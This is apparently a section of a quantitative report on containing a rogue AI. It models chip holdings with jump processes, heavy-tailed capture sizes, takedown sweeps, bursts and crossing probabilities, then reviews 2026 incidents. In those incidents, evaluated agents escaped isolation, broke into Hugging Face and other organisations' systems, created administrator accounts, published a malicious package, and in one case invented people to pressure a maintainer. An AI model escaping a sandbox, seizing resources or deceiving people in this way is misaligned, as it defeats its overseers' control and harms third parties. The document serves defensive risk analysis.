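In one multiplicative example, jumps multiply the AI's holdings by Y = 10 and arrive every 50 months on average, so λ = 0.02 a month. Between jumps, holdings decay at 0.10 a month. The jumps add λ(Y − 1) = 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 to the growth rate of the mean, so mean holdings grow at 0.08 a month. But on the typical path the jumps add only λ ln Y = 0.02 × 2.30 = 0.046, so holdings shrink at about 0.054 a month.

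Both figures are correct. One tenfold gain makes up for ln(10)/0.10 = 23 months of decay, and the AI has to wait 50 months for it on average, so a typical outbreak falls further and further behind. The mean grows anyway because a few lucky outbreaks become enormous. An AI that starts with 100 chips could be in any of these positions after 50 months:

| Tenfold gains in 50 months | Chance | Holdings at month 50 |
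|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 37% | 7 |
| 2 | 18% | 67 |
| 3 | 6% | 670 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 6,700 |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 67,000 or more |

The median outbreak has 7 chips left, while the mean is about 5,500. Over half of that mean comes from histories with ten or more jumps, which have a combined probability of about one in nine million. In those histories the AI would hold at least 6.7 billion H100-equivalents, far more than exist. A realistic ceiling on hardware would therefore reduce the mean sharply without changing the median.

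Ordinary noise can also separate the mean from the typical path. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, simulated growth with noise but no jumps, using a mean growth rate of 0.05 and a variance of 0.2 per unit of time. The mean grew at 5% while the typical path shrank at 5%, because the σ²/2 correction subtracts 0.10 from the growth rate. An average over many paths follows the mean at first, then falls below it. With every path starting at 1, the typical average over N paths first differed from the mean by 1.0 after roughly 9.5 + 3.9 ln N units of time. Averaging about a thousand paths instead of following one therefore only quadruples that time.

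If there are many independent footholds, their combined holdings follow the mean for as long as there are enough footholds to include the lucky histories that dominate the mean. For tenfold jumps at a rate of 0.02 a month, the number needed grows at roughly 28% a month. A thousand footholds would track the mean for about two years and a million for about four. Shared causes shorten these periods, because a thousand footholds that all rely on one vulnerability are closer to a single foothold.

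For a defender facing one outbreak, the typical path is a forecast of what will probably happen. But it is a poor measure of danger, because it would look equally reassuring whether the rare jumps were hundredfold or harmless. At the same arrival rate, hundredfold jumps would still leave the typical path shrinking slightly, at about 0.008 a month. The mean, by contrast, can look alarming because of histories that can't occur. The danger depends on the crossing probability, which neither growth rate gives.

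Whether the outbreak is growing depends on how often jumps arrive and which growth rate is used. The typical path grows if tenfold jumps come more often than once every 23 months, and the mean grows if they come more often than once every 90 months. If the interval is between 23 and 90 months, an analyst using the mean can report that the outbreak is growing, while another using the typical path can report from the same data that it is dying out.

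### Capturing sites of different sizes

For captured data centres, the additive form is more realistic. Suppose the AI captures sites at a rate of 0.2 a month, once every five months on average, and the mean site has 600 chips. Holdings follow

dR = (g − c)R dt + D dN.

A smooth approximation replaces these captures with a steady inflow of 0.2 × 600 = 120 chips a month. As with the steady supply of new footholds in the smooth model, holdings then settle where inflow balances decay, at 120/0.10 = 1,200 chips. From a foothold of 100, they reach about 870 after a year and 1,100 after two, and never come close to 10,000.

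The smooth approximation gives the exact mean because the equation is linear in R, but no actual outbreak follows the mean. Holdings fall by 39% over an average wait of five months, then jump by D, the size of the next site, so the outcome depends on the distribution of D. Two candidate distributions have the same mean of 600. The exponential distribution gives P(D > x) = exp(−x/600). The Pareto distribution, with a minimum of 100 and an exponent of 1.2, gives P(D > x) = (100/x)^1.2.

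| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Mean site | 600 | 600 |
| Median site | 416 | 178 |
| Chance that a site exceeds 1,000 chips | 19% | 6% |
| Chance that a site exceeds 10,000 chips | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 250 |
| Share of all captured chips that comes from sites above 10,000 | One millionth | 40% |

The Pareto world looks safer most of the time. Its median site is less than half the size of the other world's, and captures of more than 1,000 chips are a third as common. As long as the AI captures no site above 10,000 chips, its holdings average about 720 chips instead of 1,200. Defenders who watched for a few years could easily mistake the Pareto world for the milder threat.

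An exponent of 1.2 also implies infinite variance, which can't be true of data centres because no site is larger than the largest cluster in existence. Merton likewise assumed that jump sizes have an upper limit. But a ceiling changes the results only modestly. If every capture above a million chips counts as exactly a million, the mean falls from 600 to about 520 and the smooth approximation settles near 1,040, while the chance of a capture above 10,000 stays the same. Containment depends on how common sites are between 10,000 chips and the ceiling.

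### Do larger rogue AIs get more jumps?

So far the arrival rate has been constant. It could rise with the AI's size, because more copies can test more passwords and search more networks at once. It could also stay flat if the limiting factor is one unusual vulnerability that a single copy could exploit, or fall if a large outbreak makes every operator more vigilant. Nobody has measured how the arrival rate changes with a rogue AI's size.

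Li and colleagues study the case where size does raise the rate. In their model, A is the quality of AI software. The next improvement arrives at the rate κA^ε and multiplies A by a random factor above one. If ε is positive, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and A is certain to reach infinity in finite time, though the date is random. If ε is zero or negative, it never does. They treat the infinity as a result of idealising the formula, since an arrival rate that levels off at some size prevents it.

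The result doesn't carry over directly to containment, because nothing in their model shrinks. Once defenders remove chips, luck can decide whether an outbreak takes off. Suppose tenfold jumps arrive at a rate of 0.02 a month for a 100-chip AI, and the rate rises with the square root of its holdings. On the typical path, jumps then offset decay at about 470 chips. An outbreak tends to grow above this tipping point and shrink below it, and its jumps become rarer as it shrinks. One early jump takes a 100-chip AI to 1,000 chips, past the tipping point, though it can still decay back below if the next jump takes a long time to arrive. If the arrival rate is instead proportional to holdings, the tipping point falls to about 220 chips.

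With a size-dependent rate, early removal also makes later jumps less likely, which strengthens the case for slowing growth.

### Takedowns and bursts

Removal can also be sudden. A cloud provider may find a pattern that identifies every rogue account and close them all in a day. If sweeps that remove 90% of holdings come once every 23 months on average, they reduce the typical path's growth rate by 0.10 a month, the same as continuous removal at 0.10 a month. But they reduce the mean's growth rate by only 0.04 a month, because an outbreak that escapes several sweeps keeps compounding. Steady removal is therefore safer than occasional large sweeps with the same typical effect.

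Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting*, analyse an extreme version, in which growth continues until a random event returns the quantity to its starting level. If growth averages μ and resets arrive at rate r, the mean stays bounded only when r exceeds μ, and it then settles at r/(r − μ) times the starting level. Suppose a rogue AI's chip holdings grow at an average of 0.10 a month and each takedown returns them to 100 chips. Mean holdings keep growing at 0.05 a month if takedowns come every 20 months on average (r = 0.05), but settle at 600 chips if they come every 8.3 months (r = 0.12).

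The AI's size averages 600 chips, but its distribution has a heavy tail. Without noise, its size at any moment follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 100 and an exponent of r/μ = 1.2, the same distribution as site sizes in the additive example. The AI would spend about 0.4% of the time above 10,000 chips, during unusually long gaps between takedowns. The variance is infinite unless takedowns come more often than once every five months. Exponential growth interrupted at random times is therefore enough to produce a heavy tail, even without large thefts. Real takedowns could work better than this model assumes if they eliminate the AI altogether, or worse if the surviving copies are those that hide best.

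Upward jumps may also come in bursts. A stolen set of credentials might open several sites, and a newly captured cluster gives the AI more capacity for the next attack. The standard model is the Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the arrival rate:

λ(t) = λ0 + Σ φ(t − ti).

Here λ0 is the baseline, ti are the times of past jumps, and φ is the boost from each one, which fades with time. The area under φ, called the branching ratio, is the average number of further jumps that one jump directly triggers. A ratio of 0.5 doubles the long-run arrival rate, because each jump leads on average to half a jump, then a quarter, and so on. If the ratio is one or more, the long-run rate has no finite value.

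Clustering matters even if the average arrival rate stays the same. A baseline of 0.01 jumps a month and a branching ratio of 0.5 give the same average rate as before, 0.02 a month. If each jump initially adds 0.25 to the monthly rate and this boost halves every 1.4 months, the chance of a second jump within six months of the first is about 41%, compared with 11% for independent arrivals. Two tenfold gains in quick succession would take a 100-chip AI to nearly 10,000 chips before removal had much effect, whereas gains four years apart would leave it close to its original size.

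The evidence for clustering in AI incidents is limited and indirect. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without incident history on two archives of AI agents at work. For the first archive, they fitted the models to records of coding agents and tested them on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors. Including history improved the forecast of when errors would occur by 10.0 nats, a logarithmic measure of fit, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. History also helped in the second archive, which had 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. But these are errors such as opening a file at the wrong path, which is very different from stealing a computing cluster. Yan and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory, describe their error labels as provisional, and say they chose the larger test set after earlier experiments with the model's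 form.

One theft could also make the next harder, because a stolen cluster makes news and other operators change their passwords. The version of the Hawkes process that Yan and colleagues present can't represent this, because past events can only raise its rate. A few jumps close together would not settle whether one jump makes another more likely, since independent arrivals at 0.2 a month produce gaps of less than a month 18% of the time. The Poisson process is a sensible default, with a burst of jumps as a stress test.

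### When jumps can be left out

Every server purchase is a small jump, so a model that included every jump would be unmanageable. Under the averaging test, many small, independent gains belong in the growth rate because they average out to a steady rate. A few large gains do not average out, so they need their own term.

Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the time to reach any given level converges to the time in the smooth equation as improvements become smaller and proportionally more frequent. They also calculate how long the first doubling takes for different sizes of improvement, holding the initial average growth of the logarithm fixed. It takes 3.94 months in the smooth equation, 3.97 with 1% improvements, 4.36 with 10% improvements and 14.95 with tenfold improvements. The tenfold case takes much longer because nothing happens until the first improvement arrives, and that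 improvement far overshoots the doubling. By their formula for equal-sized improvements, the standard deviation of the explosion date is about 4% of its average with 1% improvements and 65% with tenfold improvements.

In the running example, gains of 1% that arrive 18 times a month add 0.18 to the mean's monthly growth rate, as do tenfold gains that arrive 0.02 times a month. With the small gains, the typical path grows at 0.079 a month, almost the same as the mean's 0.08. After 50 months, one standard deviation of chance variation moves holdings up or down by a factor of only about 1.35, so a smooth model is fine. With the tenfold gains, that factor is ten, and the typical path shrinks.

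A defender can estimate how many gains to expect over the period that matters and compare the largest plausible one with the gap to the danger threshold. If the AI captures 20 sites a month with an average of six chips each, and the sizes follow an exponential distribution, its holdings settle around 1,200 chips with a standard deviation of about 85, so the smooth model describes that outbreak well. If it captures one site every five months with an average of 600 chips each, the average holdings are the same but the standard deviation is about 850. Under the Pareto distribution the standard deviation is not finite, and more captures don't make the smooth model much more accurate, because the largest one still makes up a substantial part of the total.

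Independence is the easiest condition to overlook. If the AI captures a thousand servers over a year through separate mistakes, they can be included in the growth rate, but if it captures them all in one night through the same flaw, they are a single jump, however small each server is. When captures are small and their number rises in proportion to the AI's holdings, they behave like compound growth, so g probably already includes them. Counting them again in λ would overstate the danger from the rogue AI.

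## Calculate the chance of crossing the danger threshold

With jumps, a negative net growth rate no longer guarantees containment. In both jump examples, the captured sites and the tenfold gains, the AI starts with 100 H100-equivalents, its holdings shrink at a rate of 0.10 a month between jumps, and the danger threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the same net growth rate, the probability of crossing that threshold ranges from negligible to several percent. The calculations use standard probability theory, and the numbers are illustrative.

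### One site above 10,000 chips

In the Pareto version of the captured-sites example, each site has a 0.00398 probability (about 1 in 250) of having more than 10,000 chips. At one capture every five months, the AI would capture an average of 12 sites in 60 months.

If captures follow a Poisson process and their sizes are independent, the captures above 10,000 chips form a Poisson process of their own, with a rate of 0.2 × 0.00398, or about 0.0008 a month. The chance of at least one in 60 months is therefore

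1 − exp(−0.2 × 60 × 0.00398) = 4.7%.

The net growth rate does not appear in this formula. A capture of 12,000 chips takes the AI over the threshold whether it held 5 or 500 chips the day before.

The formula slightly understates the probability of crossing the threshold, because the AI usually already holds some chips when it makes the large capture. In this example it holds 720 on average, so capturing a site with 9,280 is enough, and the probability rises to about 5.1%.

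The formula also assumes that the AI survives between captures, which it nearly always does here. Without any captures, 100 chips take 46 months to shrink below one, and the chance of waiting that long for a capture is about 1 in 10,000. The monthly risk therefore stays close to 0.08%. The average wait for a site above 10,000 chips is about 105 years, but the chance of one within five years is 1 in 20, which is high for an event that could be irreversible.

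### The same average with exponential sizes

Now suppose site sizes follow an exponential distribution with the same mean of 600 chips. A single site above 10,000 chips is practically impossible, so the calculation has to include crossings that take several captures.

The first step is to find how the AI's holdings are distributed in the long run. Write d for the net decay rate, 0.10, m for the mean site size, 600, λ for the arrival rate, 0.2, and f(x) for the density of holdings at x chips. In the long run, the AI passes any level x as often on the way up as on the way down. It passes downwards through decay, at the rate d·x·f(x) a month. It passes upwards when it holds y chips, fewer than x, and captures a site larger than x − y. So

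d·x·f(x) = λ ∫ f(y) exp(−(x − y)/m) dy,

with the integral running from 0 to x. The solution is proportional to x^(λ/d − 1) exp(−x/m), which is a gamma distribution. *Scaling of shot noise processes* (2019) gives the same result for what physicists call shot noise, a signal that random pulses push up and that decays in between. Here λ/d is 2, so f(x) = x exp(−x/600)/600².

At 10,000 chips the density is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per chip. Multiplying this by the decay of 1,000 chips a month gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ crossings a month, or a chance of about 0.01% in 60 months. The Pareto figure is about 500 times higher, even though the arrival rate, mean site size and net growth rate are the same.

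A published formula confirms this result. For a high threshold b, the average wait before the first crossing is approximately

(1/d) × Γ(λ/d) × (b/m)^(−λ/d) × exp(b/m),

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(2) = 1. Brémont (2025), in *Beyond Poisson*, gives this as the classical result for Poisson arrivals and extends it to other arrival patterns. In the running example it comes to 623,000 months, or about 52,000 years. Brémont also shows that the time of the first crossing becomes exponentially distributed as the threshold rises, so dividing 60 months by the average wait gives the crossing probability.

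The formula is exact only in the limit of a high threshold. *Exact mean first-passage time and a Poisson-smoothing crossover in renewal shot noise* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) derives a series that holds at any threshold. Here the series gives a mean time to reach the threshold of about 716,000 months, which lowers the crossing probability from 0.0096% to 0.0084%. The paper's result for other starting levels implies that an AI that begins with 100 chips instead of none reaches the threshold only about half a month sooner on average, so almost all of the danger in this model comes from future captures rather than the chips it starts with.

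### One big jump or several smaller ones

A gain of 10,000 chips can come from one site of 10,000 or two sites of 5,000. If site sizes are exponentially distributed, the chance that one site exceeds 10,000 is exp(−16.7). The chance that two sites each exceed 5,000 is exp(−8.3) × exp(−8.3), which is the same number. The same holds for every other way of splitting the total between two sites, so two sites together are about 18 times as likely to exceed 10,000 as one site alone.

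If site sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the chance that one site exceeds 10,000 is 1 in 250, while the chance that two sites each exceed 5,000 is about 1 in 12,000. Capturing one site above 10,000 is therefore nearly fifty times more likely than capturing two above 5,000.

According to the single-big-jump principle, when gain sizes have a heavy tail, a very large total almost always comes from one very large gain, with little from the others. If S is the sum of a fixed number of independent gains and M is the largest of them, then P(S > z) divided by P(M > z) approaches one as z grows. Höll and Barkai (2021), in *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments*, trace the principle to 1964 and contrast it with narrow distributions, where an extreme total builds up from many small gains. *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*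 (2025) calls the first mechanism "catastrophe" and the second "conspiracy", in which all the random inputs shift together as though they came from a different distribution.

The basic principle applies to plain sums, but a rogue AI's holdings decay between gains. Höll and Barkai study a process in which a fixed fraction of the previous level remains at each step and a new random gain arrives. They find that when gains follow a Pareto distribution, a very high peak is about as large as the largest single gain. In a two-step simulation with an exponent of 1.5, the correlation between the peak and the largest gain was 0.999 among the top 1% of cases, compared with 0.119 when gains were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For plain sums, they also suggest a correction that replaces every gain except the largest with the average gain, much like the 720 chips added above.

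About nine in ten crossings in the Pareto example include a single capture of more than 10,000 chips, but almost none do in the exponential example. The average wait for a single site that large in the exponential example is 86 million months, about 120 times the average wait for any crossing. Wang and Zhang use the gap between these waits to measure how much sooner a crossing happens because captures accumulate.

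A single catastrophic capture also gives the AI much more time to entrench itself than a crossing with exponential capture sizes. Exponential sizes are memoryless, so the AI passes the threshold by 600 chips on average, however many it held before the last capture. If removal continued as before, the AI would fall back below 10,000 chips within about three weeks. A Pareto site that exceeds 10,000 chips has a median size of about 17,800, and shrinking back from that would take nearly six months.

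Timing matters much more when crossing the threshold depends on accumulation, because captures must come close together before decay undoes them. Brémont shows that bursts of arrivals make crossings much faster when sizes are exponential. Suppose captures still come every five months on average, but the gaps between them follow a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5, which produces more very short gaps and more very long ones. Using Wang and Zhang's series, the average time to cross the threshold then falls from 716,000 months to about 87,000, and the probability of crossing within 60 months rises to 0.07%. With Pareto sizes, that probability would stay near 5%, since one capture is enough whenever it comes.

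The principle can fail when jumps have a maximum size. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) shows this for spreading particles, whose finite speed cuts off the far tail of the distances they cover. For a rogue AI, the limit is the largest site it could capture. If no site held more than 10,000 chips, the AI could cross the threshold only by accumulating captures, and the Pareto crossing probability would fall to about 0.5%.

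A heavy tail also does not increase the danger at every threshold. If 1,000 chips were enough to make the AI hard to contain, nearly every outbreak in the exponential example would cross that threshold within 60 months, because the AI's holdings average 1,200 chips. In the Pareto example, nearly half would capture no site that large in that time. The heavy tail matters when the threshold is far above the AI's usual holdings, and its effect then depends on the tail's exponent, which nobody has measured for capturable data centres.

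### Tenfold gains and Lundberg's bound

Multiplicative jumps need a different calculation, because how much the AI gains depends on its current size. In this example, each jump multiplies holdings by ten, jumps arrive at a rate of 0.02 a month, and the AI must grow 100-fold to reach the threshold.

The underlying model comes from insurance, where the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced it in 1903 to study how an insurer goes bankrupt. Premiums come in steadily, claims arrive at random, and the insurer is ruined when claims exceed premiums by more than its reserves. In the containment version, steady decay corresponds to premiums, tenfold gains to claims, and the distance between foothold and threshold on a logarithmic scale to reserves.

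The method looks for a power θ such that the average of R^θ neither grows nor shrinks. Decay reduces R^θ at the rate 0.10θ, while each jump multiplies it by 10^θ. The two effects cancel when

0.02 × (10^θ − 1) = 0.10θ.

Apart from zero, the only solution is θ ≈ 0.60, the Lundberg exponent. The average of (R/R0)^θ stays at 1, which limits how often R can become large. If the AI has probability p of ever reaching 100 times its foothold, those cases contribute at least p × 100^0.60 to the average. This contribution can't exceed 1, so p is at most 100^(−0.60), or about 6%.

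The true probability is lower than the bound, which ignores the fact that a tenfold gain usually overshoots the threshold. An exact calculation for jumps of equal size gives 3.9%, of which 2.3 percentage points come from crossings in the first 60 months. At least three jumps have to arrive in quick succession, because decay between jumps always leaves two slightly short of the threshold. These crossings therefore come from accumulation, as they do with exponential sites, but they are far more likely because each gain builds on the last.

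The typical path shrinks whenever a positive Lundberg exponent exists, and the mean still grows if that exponent is below one. The exponent here is 0.60, so the mean grows even though at least 94% of these outbreaks never reach the threshold.

The bound falls slowly as the threshold rises, by a factor of four for each tenfold increase, compared with a factor of 16 for Pareto sites. This result is less reliable at high thresholds, because the assumption that every jump multiplies holdings by ten becomes less plausible as the AI grows. For example, there may be no vulnerability that gives an AI with 10,000 chips another 90,000.

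### EleutherAI's test with volatile rates

Those results come from simple models with invented numbers. EleutherAI also has a larger model of uncooperative AI labour, in which the uncooperative share stayed below the 10% high-risk line in about 35% of simulated worlds. For each world, EleutherAI draws seven inputs at random, including leakage, self-propagation and the observed fraction of misbehaviour, and holds them constant. In a related test, it let leakage and self-propagation vary over time, with either light-tailed or heavy-tailed fluctuations.

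| Volatility of the rates | Worlds below 10%, light-tailed | Worlds below 10%, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Moderate (20%) | 29% | 25% |
| High (40%) | 27% | 20% |

The share of safe worlds was 25% with heavy-tailed fluctuations at moderate volatility and 27% with light-tailed fluctuations at twice the volatility. With heavy tails at high volatility, the share fell from 35% to 20%, a loss of more than two fifths. EleutherAI used 260 draws for its main figure. If the volatility test used as many, each percentage could easily be three points off, so the gap between 25% and 27% means little, but the fall from 35% to 20% is too large for sampling error to explain.

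EleutherAI's explanation is that good and bad periods for uncooperative AI don't cancel out. Its example is a new way for the AI to propagate, which works until someone blocks the channel. A period of unusually good opportunities could lead to a permanent loss of control, while a period of unusually poor ones adds little safety.

EleutherAI calls the analysis exploratory and says its model has serious limitations for this purpose. It doesn't think the model represents loss of control especially well, so it counted worlds above 10% instead of full takeovers. It thinks handling volatility properly would require a model that credibly represents loss-of-control events. This limitation probably makes the test too mild, because in the published equations the effect of a bad spell fades once the rates return to normal.

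The table supports the general claim that heavy tails can make a contained system less safe. But its percentages can't be used as crossing probabilities, because the fluctuations affect growth rates, not holdings.

### When variation ends an outbreak

Epidemiologists have found that variation can also help the defenders. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, 2005) studied diseases in which a few people infect many others and most infect nobody. It compared outbreaks with the same average number of new infections per case but different amounts of variation around that average.

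In their model, the number of people each case infects has a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and variance R0 + R0²/k. A smaller dispersion parameter k means more variation, and as k grows, the distribution approaches a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 1.5, the disease grows on average, but 22% of cases infect nobody under Poisson variation, and 69% infect nobody at k = 0.16, the value Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated for SARS.

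An outbreak that starts with one case dies out if the chain of infection from each person that case infects dies out. With Poisson variation around a mean of 1.5 infections per case, the probability of extinction q satisfies q = exp(−1.5(1 − q)), which gives 42%. With a negative binomial of the same mean, q = (1 + 1.5(1 − q)/k)^(−k), which gives about 90% at k = 0.16. Outbreaks usually die out under the negative binomial because their first few cases are unlikely to include a superspreader, but the minority that survive grow explosively.

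This is consistent with the earlier results. More variation around a fixed mean makes the mean a less reliable predictor of any one outbreak, so a growing outbreak is more likely to die out and a shrinking one is more likely to become large. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can occur even when the mean is below one. At a mean of 0.8, the chance that a single case leads to an outbreak of at least 100 is about 0.14% with Poisson variation and 0.85% at k = 0.16.

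The size of the effect depends on k, which is hard to measure. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports a median k of 0.87 for SARS when the calculation leaves out cases at the ends of transmission chains, on the assumption that the records are incomplete. If k is 0.87, the chance of extinction at a mean of 1.5 is 69% instead of 90%.

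The more serious limitation is that a rogue AI may start with many copies. A foothold of 100 chips could run 50 copies of the Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested. If each copy started an independent line with a 90% chance of extinction, the chance that all 50 lines died out would be about 0.5%. With five copies, it would be 59%. Variation therefore offers real protection against a single escaped copy, but almost none against an AI with a substantial foothold.

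The chance of crossing the threshold also depends on whether successful copies pass on their advantage. In the epidemic model, the people a superspreader infects are no more infectious than anyone else. That assumption fits copies that differ only in the machines they find, but not copies that inherit whatever helps them spread. EleutherAI describes this kind of inheritance in uncooperative labour. If half of a pool preserves its behaviour strongly and half weakly, the strong half makes up more of the next generation, and the whole pool becomes better at reproducing itself.

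Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also compared two kinds of control. Population-wide control reduces everyone's infectiousness by the same proportion, while individual-specific control stops some people from infecting anyone and leaves the rest unaffected. They found that individual-specific control works better when both reduce average transmission by the same amount.

Suppose each case would infect three others on average, with Poisson variation, and controls cut that average to 1.5. If the controls make every case half as infectious, an outbreak from one case dies out 42% of the time. If they instead isolate a random half of cases completely, it dies out 71% of the time, because a chain ends whenever isolation stops all of its current cases. For a rogue AI, the equivalent options are to make every copy earn or spread half as fast, or to shut down a random half of the copies before they reproduce.

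Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that control improves dramatically if it can target the most infectious people rather than random people, so they stress the need for traits that predict high infectiousness in advance. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* similarly argues that preventing superspreading events is likely to control the disease when k is small, but that the virus persists easily and is hard to eradicate when k is large. *Population genetic models for the spatial spread of adaptive variants* cites analyses from the first half of 2020 that suggest the potential gain can be large, with as few as 2% to 10% of infected people accounting for up to 80% of SARS-CoV-2 transmission.

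Superspreaders are only partly analogous to data centres. A superspreader causes many separate infections, while a captured cluster provides its hardware all at once. But in both cases, the average is a poor guide to where control would do the most good.

### Smooth-model conclusions that survive

Containment still fails if copies spread faster than they are removed. Adding upward jumps to the same steady growth can only make the number of copies cross the threshold sooner. At a net growth rate of +0.10, the smooth model reaches the threshold in 46 months. With jumps added, 46 months is the latest crossing time instead of the expected one. The exception is an outbreak of very few copies, which can die out by chance.

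A reduction in g is still worth as much as an equal increase in c, provided that neither changes how often jumps arrive or how large they are. All the crossing formulas depend on the two rates only through the difference between them. How much that difference matters, however, varies widely between the examples:

| Kind of jump | Crossing probability at net decay 0.10 | Crossing probability at net decay 0.20 |
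|---|---|---|
| None (smooth model) | 0 | 0 |
| Captured sites, exponential sizes, 60 months | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Captured sites, Pareto sizes, 60 months | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Tenfold gains, at any time | 3.9% | 0.3% |

Doubling the decay rate cuts the risk roughly tenfold when crossings come from accumulated gains, because faster decay prevents the gains from building on one another. It barely changes the risk when one capture is enough to cross the threshold. The strategy drawn from the smooth model, pushing the net growth rate further down, therefore still works well in two of the three jump examples but does almost nothing in the third.

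The jump model is more sensitive than the smooth model to errors in the threshold. If site sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the chance of a single capture large enough to cross the threshold within 60 months is 10% for a threshold of 5,000 chips, 4.7% for 10,000 and 2% for 20,000. The choice of 10,000 was only a convention, so uncertainty about the threshold alone makes the crossing probability uncertain by a factor of about five.

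Very fast removal can still help against Pareto captures, because it can extinguish the AI before it makes a large one. At a net decay rate of 1.0 a month, 100 chips shrink to less than one in 4.6 months, and the AI has a 40% chance of disappearing before it captures anything. Over its whole life it would capture fewer than two sites on average, and its chance of capturing one above 10,000 chips would be about 0.7%. To achieve this against a growth rate of 0.15 a month, defenders would have to reclaim the average rogue chip in less than four weeks. They would also have to find any dormant copies, because a weights file on a forgotten disk uses no chips and could restart the outbreak.

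## Estimate how often jumps happen and how large they are

The running example assumed that a rogue AI captures a site every five months on average and that site sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2. Nobody has data on rogue AIs capturing data centres. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents broke into other people's systems during tests. These agents weren't fully rogue, because their developers were still able to shut them down and did so. But the break-ins give a first idea of how often a rogue AI might make such gains and how large they could be.

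Most accounts of these incidents describe an agent gaining access, meaning that it can read data or run commands on someone else's machine. In a resource jump, by contrast, the agent gets computing power or money that it can use for its own purposes, such as running another copy of itself. The containment model counts only these resources, and only for as long as the AI still controls them after defenders respond.

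### Break-ins during tests

In the largest known case, in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them solve their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

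The agents gained a lot of access but fewer resources. The 41 servers carried out commands for models that ran on OpenAI's own hardware. Converting the servers into H100-equivalents would require knowing what chips they contain, and a machine that processes datasets may have no AI chips.

How long the agents kept what they took depends on whether we count a single agent or the whole group. A run that ends after an hour keeps nothing itself, but later runs can use what it leaves behind. Agents first gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI server on June 26. An alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, but they decided it didn't need to stop, and the agents kept control for nine days until OpenAI took the server offline. By July 8, other agents had found a different way out. On July 19, agents running another model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and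 used it to become administrators again.

Agents also became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's managed cloud service, the closest any of these cases comes to capturing a data centre. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and by the early hours of July 20 responders were removing the agents' software and 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An owner who monitors a cluster can therefore take it back within about a day.

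An analyst could count all this as one incident or as at least three break-ins, and the second choice would at least triple the estimated arrival rate. The break-ins weren't independent. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised, where agents in later evaluations could pick them up. A Hawkes process models this pattern, in which one jump makes the next more likely. The episode is more direct evidence of bursts than the error logs of coding agents. But an analyst can't estimate a branching ratio from one connected episode, because that requires knowing how often a first success leads to another.

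After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online.

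Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour, before the registry removed it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

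None of the models copied itself out. One needed a phone number, tried several ways to get the money for it, and failed. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic didn't notify the organisations until July 27. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. An intruder that wanted to stay might have had weeks or months, so the running example's removal rate of 0.25 a month, or an average stay of four months, is plausible for quiet access. A stolen cluster running AI models at full load would be much easier to notice.

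The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own case on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The most serious attempts all failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did create online accounts, which later agents found and reused.

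More cases emerged in the autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Confronting What Lurks in the Shadows* describes agents that copied information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere. The information was already public, and OpenAI found no unauthorised account access, so this case doesn't count as access. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI models under test had read business records on Indian organisations' live systems. None of the organisations had detected it, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026).

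| Case | Access gained | Resources gained | Resources kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | 41 servers, four private repositories, administrator-level access to clusters | Use of the servers, plus outside storage and relays | OpenAI began removing the agents' footholds on July 20 |
| OpenAI's internal systems, June and July | Administrator control of a server and later a cluster | Control of the machines and new accounts | Nine days for the server, about a day for the cluster |
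| Three organisations in Anthropic's review | Credentials, a database and company systems | 15 systems ran the agent's package | The package stayed online for about an hour |
| AISI's exercise, July | The most serious attempts failed | Online accounts | Later agents reused some accounts |
| Indian organisations, October disclosure | Business records | None reported | None reported |

No AI in these cases took over an AI cluster and ran copies of itself there beyond its developer's reach, so the number of confirmed dangerous jumps is zero.

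### How much can 122 runs rule out?

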